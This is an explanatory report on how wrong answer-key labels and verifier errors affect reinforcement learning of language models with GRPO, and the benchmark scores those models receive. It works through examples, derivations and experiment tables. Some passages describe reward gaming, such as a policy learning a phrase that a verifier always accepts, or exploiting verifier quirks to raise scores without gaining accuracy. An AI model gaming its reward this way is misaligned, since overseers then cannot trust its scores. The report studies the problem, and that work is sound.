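# How wrong labels affect reinforcement learning of language models and the scores those models receive

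## How a reference answer becomes a reward and a score

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on questions whose answers a computer can check. The model writes an answer, a program compares it with a stored answer, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like those that matched more likely. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training a family of open language models, introduced the name, and *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) made the method popular.

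The stored answer is called the reference label, or answer key. It is usually a number or a formula in mathematics, and in programming it is a set of tests that the model's code must pass. A program called the verifier compares the model's answer with the reference label and returns the reward, which in the simplest case is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

The same comparison also produces benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with reference labels, and a model's score is the share of its responses that the verifier accepts. Reference labels contain errors, and their owners seldom revisit them. Land and Bikel (2026) observe in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* that benchmark labels are frozen at release and carried, errors included, into later benchmarks. Such errors may change what a model learns, and they may also change what one can conclude from its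 score. These effects are separate, because a wrong label in a training set affects the model itself, while a wrong label in a benchmark distorts only the measurement.

### One question in training

GSM8K is a collection of grade-school math word problems. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) divides it into about 7,500 problems for training and 1,000 for testing. In one training problem, which *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) reproduces, Natalia sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May. The task is to find how many clips she sold altogether, and the reference label is 72.

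The model being trained is called the policy, because the algorithm treats it as a probability distribution over responses. It may answer the question about Natalia differently each time. Each response sampled during training is called a rollout. Suppose the policy produces eight rollouts for this question (*DeepSeek-R1* used sixteen per question). Three work out that half of 48 is 24, add it to 48, and end with 72. Three double 48 and end with 96, and two stop at 24. The verifier ignores the reasoning and compares the final number of each rollout with the reference answer, 72. The three rollouts that end with 72 receive a reward of 1, and the other five receive 0.

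Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm used in most experiments on label error, then converts each of the eight rewards into an advantage, which is the reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. The update raises the probability of each word in the three rollouts that ended in 72 and lowers the probability of each word in the other five. Every step of a rewarded response is therefore reinforced, including any step that was unnecessary or wrong.

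At the scale of real training, nobody looks at these rewards one by one. Each step of the *DeepSeek-R1* procedure used 32 questions with 16 rollouts each, so a single update used 512 rewards, and the first of its models went through 10,400 steps. The model uses the same parameters for every question, so a reward for Natalia's clips also changes how it handles other word problems. This makes training useful, but it also means that an error in one label can affect how the model answers other questions.

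### One question in grading

Grading a finished model does not change its parameters. The evaluator gives the model a test question, the verifier compares the response with the reference label, and the resulting 1 or 0 is averaged with the results from the other questions.

*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow et al., 2025) gives an example from SVAMP, another set of elementary word problems. Someone has 14 bags with an equal number of cookies in each, and 28 cookies and 86 candies in total. The task is to find the number of bags of cookies. The problem states the answer, 14, but the reference label is 2, the number of cookies in each bag. A model therefore scores 0 if it reads the question properly and 1 if it divides 28 by 14 out of habit.

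In a benchmark, the wrong label only makes one model's average slightly too low and the other's slightly too high. If the same label were in a training set, rollouts that divided 28 by 14 would earn the reward, and the update would make that kind of misreading more likely.

### False positives and false negatives

A verifier produces a false positive when it rewards an incorrect response, and a false negative when it fails to reward a correct one. "Correct" here means that the final answer is actually right, whether or not it matches the label. Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers* that this definition is a choice. A designer who cares about valid reasoning would also count a right answer reached through flawed steps as a false positive, as Cobbe and colleagues did.

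Take 100 responses, with counts invented for illustration:

| | Reward 1 | Reward 0 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct responses | 36 | 4 (false negatives) | 40 |
| Incorrect responses | 3 (false positives) | 57 | 60 |
| Total | 39 | 61 | 100 |

The false negative rate is the share of correct responses that go unrewarded, 4 out of 40, or 10%. The false positive rate is the share of incorrect responses that earn a reward, 3 out of 60, or 5%. (Youden's J, which is one minus both rates, measures how informative the reward is; here it is 0.85.)

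It is easy to calculate the false negative rate with the wrong denominator. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines the rate as above, but illustrates it with an audit that measured the share of rejected responses that were correct. In the table, that share is 4 out of 61, a little under 7%.

The distinction matters more on hard questions. If the policy gives 20 correct and 180 incorrect responses and the two error rates stay the same, the verifier rewards 18 of the correct responses and 9 of the incorrect ones. A third of all rewards then go to wrong answers, although the false positive rate is still 5%. A developer who knows only an error rate therefore knows rather little about the rewards that a particular model will receive.

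### Wrong labels and wrong comparisons

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) distinguishes two causes of wrong rewards: annotation errors, where the reference label is wrong, and verifier errors, where the label is right but the verifier compares the model's answer with it incorrectly.

The cookie question has a wrong label, which usually produces both kinds of mistake. Here, responses of 14 become false negatives and responses of 2 become false positives. Improving the verifier would not help, because it already compares the responses with the label correctly.

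Errors can also arise when the response is compared with the label. A typical verifier extracts the answer from the response, normalises it (by stripping units and spaces, for example) and tests whether it equals the label. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, notes that each of these steps is a design decision that can fail. If the label is "1/2" and the response ends in "0.5", a program that compares character strings will reject a correct answer. *TinyV* (2025) lists a case in which the only difference is a space, "2 x" against "2x". More elaborate verifiers use long lists of hand-written equivalence rules, but *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) explains why these lists never quite suffice. In a geometry problem, for example, 0.5π and 90° are the same angle, but a rule would have to take the context into account to accept one for the other.

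Verifier errors and wrong labels also need different repairs. A programmer can fix a verifier once so that it treats 0.5 and 1/2 as equal, and the fix applies to every question. To correct a wrong label, someone has to work through that particular question. Zhu and Kang regard verifier errors as engineering problems that can often be fixed, and wrong labels as the lasting bottleneck. This seems fair for short mathematical answers, but less obviously so when the verifier is itself a language model, which can accept a wrong answer because it sounds confident.

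Some cases fall between the two. A question may have several right answers while the key holds only one. If the task is to name a prime between 20 and 30 and the label is 23, an answer of 29 earns nothing. Zhu and Kang count this as an annotation defect. Incomplete tests for code can instead accept wrong programs. For example, a suite that never tries an empty list will accept a program that crashes on one. Sometimes the question itself is flawed. Vendrow and colleagues quote a GSM8K problem that begins with ten cow stalls and later has twenty. No answer to it is correct, so the counts in the table above don't apply to it. When they cleaned benchmarks, they corrected the labels of well-posed questions and deleted questions like this one.

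### Random errors, systematic errors and persistent wrong labels

Wrong rewards can differ in their pattern as well as their frequency. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines an error as random if its probability depends only on whether the response is correct, and not on anything else about the question or the response. It is as if the verifier reached the right verdict and then flipped it with some fixed probability.

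Few verifiers behave like that, but those that test code come close. To test a program, the training system runs it in a sandbox, an isolated environment on a server. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes sandboxes that occasionally became slow enough to cause timeouts. A correct program that times out because its server was busy loses its reward for a reason unrelated to the program. These errors are all false negatives, since an incorrect program would have earned no reward anyway. The match is still imperfect because a long-running program is more likely to time out than a quick one.

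A systematic error depends on the question or on features of the response. Xin describes a verifier that allows for rounding by accepting any number within one part in ten thousand of the reference label. It rejects an answer of 501 when the label is 500, but accepts 10,001 when the label is 10,000. The verifier therefore consistently accepts off-by-one mistakes when the label is 10,000 or more and rejects them when it is smaller.

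During training, a policy can adapt to systematic errors but not to random ones. If a certain phrase or format is wrongly rewarded, rollouts that contain it become more likely, and the false positive rate rises as training proceeds. If a format lowers the reward, the policy can learn to avoid it. Random errors have no pattern to exploit or avoid, so their rates stay constant. Cai and colleagues assume random errors to make the mathematics tractable, and they call the assumption a deliberately lightweight abstraction. Zhu and Kang object that rule-based verifiers are deterministic and always return the same verdict for the same response and label.

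A persistent wrong label is a reference label that is wrong every time its question comes up in training, so only the wrong answer ever earns the reward. Strictly speaking, it is a systematic error because it depends on the question, but the policy cannot avoid it by changing wording or format. *RREDCoT* (2026), a paper on assigning rewards to parts of a response, reports such labels in a set of mathematics problems. Some questions marked "Hard" looked nearly trivial and had no worked solution, and almost all of these had incorrect labels. They may have been marked "Hard" because models kept failing to match the wrong answers.

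Whether a persistent wrong label misleads the policy depends on what the policy tends to write. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call a wrong label inactive if the policy cannot produce it. Every rollout in the group then receives the same reward, 0, so the policy learns nothing from the question. They call the label active if some rollouts can match it, because training then reinforces those rollouts. The 2 in the cookie question would probably be active for a weak model, since dividing the two numbers is an easy mistake. A label of 7,316 would almost certainly be inactive.

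### Pass@k, points and seeds

The usual measure of a model's ability is pass@1, the probability that one sampled response is correct, averaged over the questions in a benchmark. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. For a question where each response is correct with probability p, *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) gives pass@k as 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is 0.2, pass@1 is 20% and pass@5 is about 67%.

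In practice p is unknown. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, sample n responses, at least as many as k, count the c correct ones, and compute the chance that k responses drawn from the n include a correct one:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 2 correct responses out of 10, the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 78%. Putting the observed 20% into the simpler formula gives 67%, and Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased.

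Pass@k is also more exposed to false positives than pass@1, because a single wrongly accepted response makes the question count as solved. If a model never answers a question correctly and the verifier randomly accepts 5% of wrong responses, measured pass@1 on that question is 5% on average, and measured pass@10 is 1 − 0.95^10, about 40%.

This report measures differences between accuracies in percentage points, or "points". A fall from 60% to 54% is 6 points, though it is a tenth of the original accuracy. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) notes that each question on a 30-question test is worth 3.3 points. One wrong label on such a test can therefore change a score by as much as some reported improvements.

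Scores also vary by chance. A seed is the number that fixes a program's random choices, and two runs that differ only in their seeds show how much of a difference is due to chance. In evaluation, the seed determines which responses the model samples. In training, it affects more than sampling. In *DAGent* (2026), a paper on research agents, the seed set both the order of the training data and the starting values of the weights being trained. Comparing one run on clean labels with one run on corrupted labels is therefore not enough to separate the effect of the labels from the effect of the seeds.

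### Training reward and true accuracy

Egashira and colleagues track two quantities during training. The verifier reward, which the policy optimises, is the average reward given by the imperfect verifier. The oracle reward is the average reward a perfect verifier would give, which is the true accuracy. In the table of 100 responses, the verifier reward is 39% and the oracle reward is 40%. They are close only because the false positives and false negatives nearly cancel.

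Reward and accuracy can each change without the other. A policy may get more reward by writing "1/2" instead of "0.5", with no gain in accuracy. If a policy learns a phrase that the verifier always accepts, its reward can reach 100% regardless of its accuracy.

A benchmark score is a third quantity. Like the training reward, it depends on reference labels and a verifier, though people often treat it as the true one. *Tulu 3* plots training rewards and test scores separately, which guards against mistaking memorisation of the training questions for improvement. But if both use the same verifier, a model that has learned to satisfy that verifier's quirks will look better on both plots.

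Measuring true accuracy requires answers that are known to be correct. Egashira and colleagues therefore trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a computer can evaluate exactly (79.637), and introduced errors of their own design into the verifier.

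## How a wrong reward changes the GRPO update

GRPO does not check whether a reward is correct, so an error in the label or the verifier counts as much as a correct verdict. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, lists complete reliance on the reward as a weakness of this kind of training and notes that even PRM800K, a carefully annotated set of graded solution steps, contains roughly 20% wrong annotations. Random errors mostly make the policy update smaller, while a persistent wrong label can reverse it.

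### The advantage and the objective

For a group of G rollouts, in which rollout i earns the reward rᵢ, the advantage described in the previous section is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / (group standard deviation + δ)

where δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero when all the rewards are equal. In the example of Natalia's clips, three of eight rollouts earned a reward. The mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation 0.484, so each of the three gets an advantage of +1.29 and each of the other five gets −0.77.

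GRPO then adjusts the policy's parameters to increase the following quantity, averaged over questions:

(1/G) Σᵢ (1/|oᵢ|) Σₜ { min[ ρᵢₜ Aᵢ , clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ ] − β KLᵢₜ }

Here oᵢ is the i-th response, |oᵢ| is its length in tokens (words and fragments of words), and t indexes those tokens. All tokens of a response share one advantage. The ratio ρᵢₜ is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the slightly older policy that generated the response. It equals 1 when the update begins and drifts from that value as the parameters change.

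The clip limits that movement. Suppose ε is 0.2 and a token had a probability of 10% when the policy sampled it. If the response has a positive advantage, the objective stops rewarding further increases once the token reaches 12%. If the advantage is negative, the push ends at 8%. The limit is the same whether the advantage came from a right verdict or a wrong one. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, tested whether clipping protects a policy from noisy rewards and found that it steadies the updates but leaves their bias in place. In the original recipe it could not have done even that much, because *DeepSeekMath* made a single update after each round of sampling, when every ratio is still exactly 1. (Clipping may have other effects under random rewards, which a later section takes up.)

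The last term is an optional penalty for drifting from a reference policy, usually the model before reinforcement learning. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and β sets the strength of the penalty. For each token, *DeepSeekMath* estimates the divergence as x − log x − 1, where x is the token's probability under the reference policy divided by its probability under the current one. The estimate is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise.

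Papers differ in their use of the KL penalty. *DeepSeekMath* set its coefficient β to 0.04. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) includes the penalty in its objective but allows β to be zero. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) and *AgentMath* (2025) omit the penalty, and *AgentMath* also raises the upper clipping limit so that rare tokens can gain probability faster. These choices affect how label noise changes the final accuracy.

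### Random errors shrink the signal

Let r be the true reward of a response, 1 if it is correct and 0 if not, and let r̃ be the reward the verifier actually returns. Write a for the false positive rate and b for the false negative rate. An incorrect response earns a reward with probability a, and a correct one with probability 1 − b. A single expression covers both cases:

expected r̃ = a + (1 − a − b) r = a + J r

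J is Youden's J, and it is the right summary of a verifier's quality because it is the size of the part of the expected reward that depends on correctness. Every response receives the other part, a, whether or not it is correct.

If the policy answers the question correctly with probability p, the average measured reward is a + Jp. The table of 100 responses in the previous section had a = 0.05, J = 0.85 and p = 0.4, which gives 0.39, the verifier reward found there by counting. GRPO now subtracts the average:

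(a + J r) − (a + J p) = J (r − p)

Subtracting the group mean cancels the constant a and leaves the clean signal, r − p, multiplied by J. A verifier that wrongly accepts 20% of incorrect answers therefore does not push the policy towards incorrect answers, because the constant it adds to the average reward is the same for every answer.

This cancellation comes from GRPO's baseline, and other training signals may lack it. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) describes a method that encourages variety among a policy's correct responses. With constant error rates, the variety it measures is again a sum of two terms: the false positive rate times the variety of all responses, and J times the variety of the correct ones. Unlike in GRPO, the first term changes with the policy, so false positives reward varying the wrong answers too. According to the paper, the formula fails when the verifier's errors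 depend on the response. The derivation above fails in that case too.

A small group shows the shrinkage directly. Take eight rollouts, four of them correct. With a perfect verifier the mean reward is 0.5 and so is the standard deviation, which gives every correct rollout an advantage of +1 and every incorrect one −1. The gap between them is 2. Now let the verifier make one false positive and one false negative:

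| | Rewards | Advantages | Mean advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rollouts | 1, 1, 1, 0 | +1, +1, +1, −1 | +0.5 |
| Incorrect rollouts | 1, 0, 0, 0 | +1, −1, −1, −1 | −0.5 |

The gap has fallen from 2 to 1. Both error rates are one in four, so J is 0.5, and the gap has shrunk by that factor. Two rollouts received an advantage of the wrong sign, so this update will make one bad response more likely and one good response less likely. Over many groups, such mistakes fall on different responses and largely cancel out.

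### What the division by the standard deviation adds

It would be natural to expect the second step of GRPO's normalisation to repair the damage. If J merely shrank all differences between rewards, their standard deviation would shrink too, and dividing by it would restore the original scale. This doesn't happen, because the errors themselves add spread. El Mansouri and colleagues expand the variance of the noisy reward as

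σ̃² = J² p(1 − p) + p b(1 − b) + (1 − p) a(1 − a)

The first term is the shrunken clean variance. The other two come from false negatives among the correct responses and false positives among the incorrect ones. In the example of eight rollouts, the first term is 0.0625 and the other two add 0.1875, so the total is 0.25, the same as with perfect rewards. GRPO therefore divides by the same standard deviation as it would with perfect rewards, and the division does not undo the shrinkage.

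El Mansouri and colleagues prove that, in general, noise multiplies the average GRPO update on a question by J × σ/σ̃, where σ is the standard deviation that perfect rewards would have. This factor never exceeds 1. In Dr. GRPO, a variant that skips the division by the standard deviation, the factor is J.

The extra ratio matters a good deal, because it makes the harm depend on how well the policy already answers the question. The following values come from putting three verifiers with the same J of 0.8 into the formula:

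| Verifier's errors | Policy correct 5% of the time | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% false positives only | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| 10% of each | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 20% false negatives only | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.41 |

On a question that the policy rarely solves, false positives remove more than half of the update and false negatives remove about a tenth. On a question that it has nearly mastered, these effects are swapped. So J alone does not determine which of two verifiers is better for GRPO. Wrong answers that pass are a greater concern when training a weak model on hard problems, while right answers that fail are a greater concern when refining a strong model.

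These factors are averages, and the effect on a single group can be very different. When only one of G rollouts earns a reward, its advantage is √(G − 1), or 2.65 in a group of eight. Suppose the policy never solves a certain question. With a perfect verifier, all eight rewards are 0 and the group produces no update. With a false positive rate of 5%, about a third of such groups contain at least one rewarded response, and if there is exactly one, its advantage is 2.65. If the errors are random, no wrong answer benefits more than another in the long run, but each of these updates still moves the parameters in a direction unrelated to the task.

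### From one update to a whole training run

To see where repeated updates lead, consider a simplified policy that chooses among a few right and wrong answers to one question, and let w be its probability of answering wrongly. In an average group, the advantage of a right answer exceeds that of a wrong one by J/σ̃. Small GRPO steps then change w at the rate

dw/dt = −c (J/σ̃) [w(1 − w)]²

where t counts training steps and c is a positive number. It contains the learning rate, and it is smaller when the policy spreads its probability over many different answers. The product w(1 − w) appears twice for separate reasons. An update needs both right and wrong rollouts to compare, and these are rarely found together when w is close to 0 or 1. The second factor comes from the softmax, the function that turns a model's internal scores into probabilities, since probabilities near 0 or 1 hardly respond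 to a change in the scores.

The direction of learning depends only on the sign of J, because the other factors on the right-hand side are positive and the leading minus sign is fixed. If J is positive, w falls towards 0 from any starting point strictly between 0 and 1. For example, a verifier that accepts every correct answer and 70% of incorrect ones has a J of 0.3, so a policy trained with it would still eventually learn the right answer. If J is zero, the average update is zero and w changes only by chance, since a finite group never reflects the policy's probabilities exactly. If J is negative, which requires the two error rates to add up to more than 100%, w rises towards 1 and training makes the policy worse.

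On this account, random errors with a positive J change how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up. The slowdown can be considerable. With both error rates at 25%, the equation implies that a policy needs 2.1 times as many steps to go from 20% accuracy to 80% as it would with perfect rewards, roughly the doubling expected from a J of 0.5. Going from 80% to 99% takes more than five times as many steps as with perfect rewards.

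False negatives cause this late slowdown. Near the end of training, almost every rollout is correct. If the verifier never rejects a correct answer, nearly all rewards are 1, so their standard deviation is tiny and dividing by it magnifies the penalty on the rare mistake. The remaining error then shrinks in proportion to 1/t², and reducing it tenfold takes about three times as many steps in total. If the verifier rejects some correct answers, the standard deviation stays well above zero however good the policy becomes, so the penalty isn't magnified in this way. The error then shrinks only as 1/t, and the same reduction takes ten times as many steps in total. False positives have no such effect at this stage, because few incorrect answers are left for the verifier to accept.

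The claim that noise affects only the speed of learning depends on several assumptions, which real training meets to different degrees. A mild one is that the steps are small and the rollouts fresh, so that clipping hardly matters. The analysis also treats each question as if it had its own parameters, although a real model shares its parameters across all questions. It assumes that the policy has some chance of answering correctly, because the equation predicts no change at w = 1. It also leaves out the KL penalty and allows unlimited training. Most important, J must be positive on each question separately. An answer key with wrong entries violates this condition, whereas a verifier that flips verdicts at random satisfies it if its error rates add up to less than 100%.

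### How delay becomes lost accuracy

Developers stop training after a fixed number of steps, so a run that learns more slowly ends with lower accuracy. Consider the policy that starts at 20% accuracy and would reach 80% with perfect rewards. With error rates of 25%, the equation predicts that it would reach about 48% in the same number of steps. It could still reach 80% with more training, but a comparison when the run stops would show a 32-point gap. Interpreting the accuracy gap in a label-noise experiment therefore requires knowing how long training ran and whether the gap was still narrowing when it stopped.

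A KL penalty has a more lasting effect, since it gives the policy a resting point short of perfect accuracy. The reward pulls towards correct answers, the penalty pulls back towards the reference policy, and training settles where the two balance. El Mansouri and colleagues derive that point for GRPO. Written in terms of odds (the probability of a correct answer divided by the probability of an incorrect one), their result is

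odds at rest = odds of the reference policy × exp( J / (β σ̃) )

Noise lowers J/σ̃, so the policy converges to a lower accuracy than with perfect rewards, and further training does not raise it. El Mansouri and colleagues also prove that the final accuracy is still higher than the reference policy's as long as J is positive. Halving J has roughly the same effect as doubling the penalty.

The proof establishes that wrong rewards reduce final accuracy, but the size of the loss depends heavily on β. Suppose the reference policy answers a question correctly 30% of the time and β is 2, a very strong penalty. The formula then gives a final accuracy of 54% with perfect rewards and 41% with error rates of 25%. With β at 0.04, the value in *DeepSeekMath*, both accuracies are too close to 100% to tell apart. The formula treats each question in isolation, so it may understate the penalty's effect in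 a real model, but it gives little reason to attribute a large loss to a weak penalty. When β is small or zero, the limited number of training steps is the more plausible cause.

### A label that is wrong every time

Now suppose the correct answer to a question is 12 but the reference label is 15. Of eight rollouts, five end in 12, two in 15 and one in 9. The verifier works perfectly and rewards the two that match the label. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433:

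| Final answer | Rollouts | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (correct) | 5 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 15 (matches the label) | 2 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | −0.58 |

The update makes 15 more likely and 12 less likely. It penalizes the correct answer exactly as much as the 9, and it pushes each wrong rollout that matches the label up three times as strongly as it pushes each correct one down.

The verifier has rejected all five correct responses, a false negative rate of 100%, and accepted two of the three incorrect ones, a false positive rate of 67%. J is therefore 1 − 0.67 − 1, or −0.67. Because J is negative, training makes the policy worse on this question. As training continues, 15 displaces 9 among the incorrect answers, so the false positive rate rises towards 100% and J falls towards −1. Once all eight rollouts end in 15, they all earn the same reward, so the updates stop and the policy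 is left giving the wrong answer.

An average over the dataset would hide this. If one question in ten looks like this one, the other nine have correct labels, and the policy is right in five of eight rollouts on every question, then the pooled rollouts have a false negative rate of 10%, a false positive rate of about 7% and a J of 0.83. A verifier with random errors at those rates would slow training somewhat. The answer key has the same overall rates, but it doesn't slow training on the nine correctly labeled questions, and on the tenth it trains the policy toward the wrong answer. More rollouts per question would average out random errors, but here they only give a more precise estimate of the wrong direction.

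### Active and inactive labels

If none of the eight rollouts had ended in 15, the label would have been inactive, as defined in the previous section. All advantages would be zero, so only a KL penalty, if used, would affect the policy update. The false negative rate would still be 100%, but there would be no false positives, so J would be 0 rather than negative.

Yang and colleagues formally define the two kinds of wrong label by what they call rollout feasibility. A wrong label is active if the policy gives it a probability above zero, and inactive if that probability is zero. A developer who sees only the rewards cannot distinguish an inactive label from a correct label on a question that is too hard for the model, because both produce groups of zeros.

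Under a literal reading of the definition, almost every label is active, because a language model gives nearly every string some tiny probability. But the effect on training depends on whether the wrong answer appears in the group. An answer with a probability of 1% appears at least once in 8% of groups of eight, but in 47% of groups of 64, the size that *DeepSeekMath* used. If it appears only once in a group of 64, its advantage is √63, or nearly 8. Larger groups usually help because they make the estimate of the mean more reliable, but they also activate more wrong labels.

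Yang and colleagues faced the same difficulty in their experiments, because a fixed list of plausible wrong answers would be active for some questions and inactive for others at any given step. Even if the policy produced each of 400 wrong labels half of the time, the chance that every label would appear at least once in eight rollouts per question would be only about 21%. They therefore chose the active labels during training, from incorrect answers the policy had just produced, and used strings the model was very unlikely to write as inactive labels.

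A wrong label can stop affecting training if the policy improves and no longer makes the mistake that the label contains. But if the mistake is common when training begins, the updates on that question make it more common, and the label continues to affect training.

Which of these happens depends partly on the other questions, because they all change the same parameters. Learning to solve correctly labelled problems can raise the probability of 12 even though the question's own label lowers it. Yang and colleagues express this as a balance. On an average step, the correct answer to a mislabelled question gains on the wrong one if

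γ (1 − ρ) G_c > ρ G_n

where ρ is the share of wrong labels, G_c and G_n are the average sizes of the advantages on correctly and wrongly labelled questions, and γ measures how strongly progress on the former carries over to the latter. If the advantages are equally large and γ is 0.5, the correct answer gains as long as fewer than a third of the labels are wrong. With a γ of 0.1, the limit drops to about 9%. The result covers only the early part of training, and it assumes that the policy starts out preferring the correct answer to the one in the key. The question above meets that condition, with five rollouts for 12 and two for 15.

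## Random reward errors and how much accuracy they cost

If random errors only slow learning, any loss of accuracy should be modest after a long training run, as long as J is positive. Experimenters test this by randomly flipping some of a nearly perfect verifier's verdicts during training, then grading the finished model with the unaltered verifier. The measured drops in accuracy range from less than one point to more than thirty, and the same error rates can produce a drop near either end of that range.

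Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) tested the theory's most basic prediction, that the sign of J decides whether a model improves, in *Rate or Fate?*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba, with GRPO on Python programming tasks for two epochs (passes over the training set) and varied J between runs. Average accuracy on held-out tasks, reported with 95% confidence bands, rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. This supports the prediction. It is weaker evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that noise changes the rate of learning without changing the final outcome (the "fate"), because two epochs cannot show where training would end.

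### Flipping the rewards of whole questions

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025, *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*) trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems with four rollouts per question. For a random share of questions, they inverted all four rewards, so that wrong answers earned 1 and right answers earned 0. With clean rewards, accuracy on MATH-500, a test of 500 competition problems, rose from 5% to a peak of 75.85%. With 40% of questions inverted (J = 0.2), it still reached 72.02%. With 50% inverted (J = 0), training collapsed.

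Qwen2.5-3B also tolerated having 40% of questions inverted, though it learned more slowly. The accuracy of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B fell to 0 at 30%. Lv and colleagues conclude that only models with strong reasoning ability are robust. They don't report the number of seeds, and they compare the best score of each run, which can hide a later decline. On their two other tests, the run with 20% of questions inverted peaked higher than the clean run, so chance differences are probably large enough to matter.

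They also rewarded Qwen2.5-7B for using any of 40 phrases such as "First I need to", without checking the answer. Accuracy still peaked at 70.21%, then declined as the responses grew too long to finish. Most of the climb from 5% therefore did not require rewards that distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Checking the answers added 5.6 points to the peak, so the 3.8-point drop to 72% is substantial by comparison.

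### Four ways of corrupting unit tests

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) compares several kinds of random error under otherwise equal conditions. Plesner and colleagues trained on 374 problems from MBPP (Mostly Basic Python Problems) and validated on 90. Each problem has three unit tests, and a program's reward is the share of tests it passes. With 16 rollouts per problem, the test results form a grid of 16 rows and three columns. The researchers flipped single cells, whole rows (all the tests of one rollout), whole columns (one test for all rollouts) or the whole grid. A given cell has the same probability of being flipped in each case, and new flips are drawn each time the problem comes up.

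With a flip probability of 10%, the best validation rewards, in per cent and with the number of seeds in brackets, were:

| What flips together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean rewards) | 90.0 (4) | 90.5 (3) |
| The whole grid | 89.1 (6) | 90.0 (3) |
| One test for all rollouts | 89.3 (2) | 89.1 (1) |
| All tests of one rollout | 86.4 (2) | 86.6 (1) |
| Single cells | 85.4 (2) | 87.5 (1) |

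Errors shared by all 16 rollouts reduce accuracy by at most 1.4 points, while errors that affect rollouts separately reduce it by 3.0 to 4.6 points. Both models show this difference, though the results come from few seeds.

For flips of the whole grid, Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B in 37 runs. They averaged two fixed evaluations late in training to avoid picking each run's highest score, which could be due to luck. Average accuracy was 89.0% without flips and between 88.2% and 88.5% at flip rates from 5% to 20%, a loss of less than one percentage point. It then fell to 87.0% at 30%, 80.6% at 40% and 35.5% at 50%.

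These averages are uncertain. At a 20% error rate, the estimated loss is 0.6 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 to a gain of 1.8. That interval accounts for variation between seeds but not for the choice of problems, and with 90 problems, each is worth 1.1 points. Plesner and colleagues therefore decline to name a safe error rate, although their paper's title makes a stronger claim.

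The experimenters never flip the −0.25 penalty for a response without a proper code block, so even at a flip rate of 50%, the model still learns to present its code correctly. Many early responses ran out of space before producing any code, so some of the improvement in every run may come from learning this format.

Why does flipping the whole grid do so little harm? If every reward r becomes 1 − r, each rollout's distance from the group mean changes sign and the standard deviation stays the same. The advantages A therefore become −A. When this happens with probability p, the expected advantage is

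(1 − p) A + p (−A) = (1 − 2p) A

At a flip rate of 20%, the average update shrinks to 60% of its size but keeps the same direction. A flipped group pushes every rollout the wrong way, but four times as many groups push the right way. This relationship applies only to groups without format penalties, and it is exact only before clipping.

The results at 40% noise look like delayed learning. On complete programs, which must pass all three tests, the best pass@1 was 81.4% with clean rewards and 75.6% with noisy ones, while the best pass@16 was 89.4% with both. The model trained on noisy rewards could solve as many problems but solved them less reliably, as one would expect from a run that stopped early.

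### Flipping the reward of each response

El Mansouri and colleagues flipped each response's reward independently, with separate rates for false positives and false negatives. They trained mainly with Dr. GRPO, the variant that does not divide by the standard deviation. Their losses are much larger. On GSM8K, Llama-3.2-1B reached 65.69% with clean rewards. With a false positive rate of 40% and a false negative rate of 50%, which leave a J of 0.1, it reached 34.98%, a loss of 30.7 points. Milder rates of 10% and 20% lowered its accuracy by 5.9 points and Qwen3-0.6B's by 4.9.

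Cai and colleagues used the same 10% and 20% error rates in mathematics training, with GRPO and five seeds, and also found that uncorrected noise lowers accuracy. Noisy training lowered scores outside mathematics too. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 50.0% instead of 60.7% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 43.9% instead of 73.9% on a set of school science questions. Training with clean rewards left both scores about where they had been. Slower learning cannot explain these drops, because a model that learned nothing would keep its old scores.

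The table below compares some of these results. Lv and colleagues' figures and the row for single rollouts on MBPP are peak values, and a dash means that no seed count was reported.

| Study | Model and test | Flipped together | False positive / false negative rate | Seeds | Clean (%) | Noisy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lv and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | question | 40% / 40% | – | 75.9 | 72.0 |
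| Plesner and colleagues | Qwen3 8B, MBPP | question | 20% / 20% | 4 | 89.0 | 88.4 |
| Plesner and colleagues | Qwen3 8B, MBPP | question | 40% / 40% | 4 | 89.0 | 80.6 |
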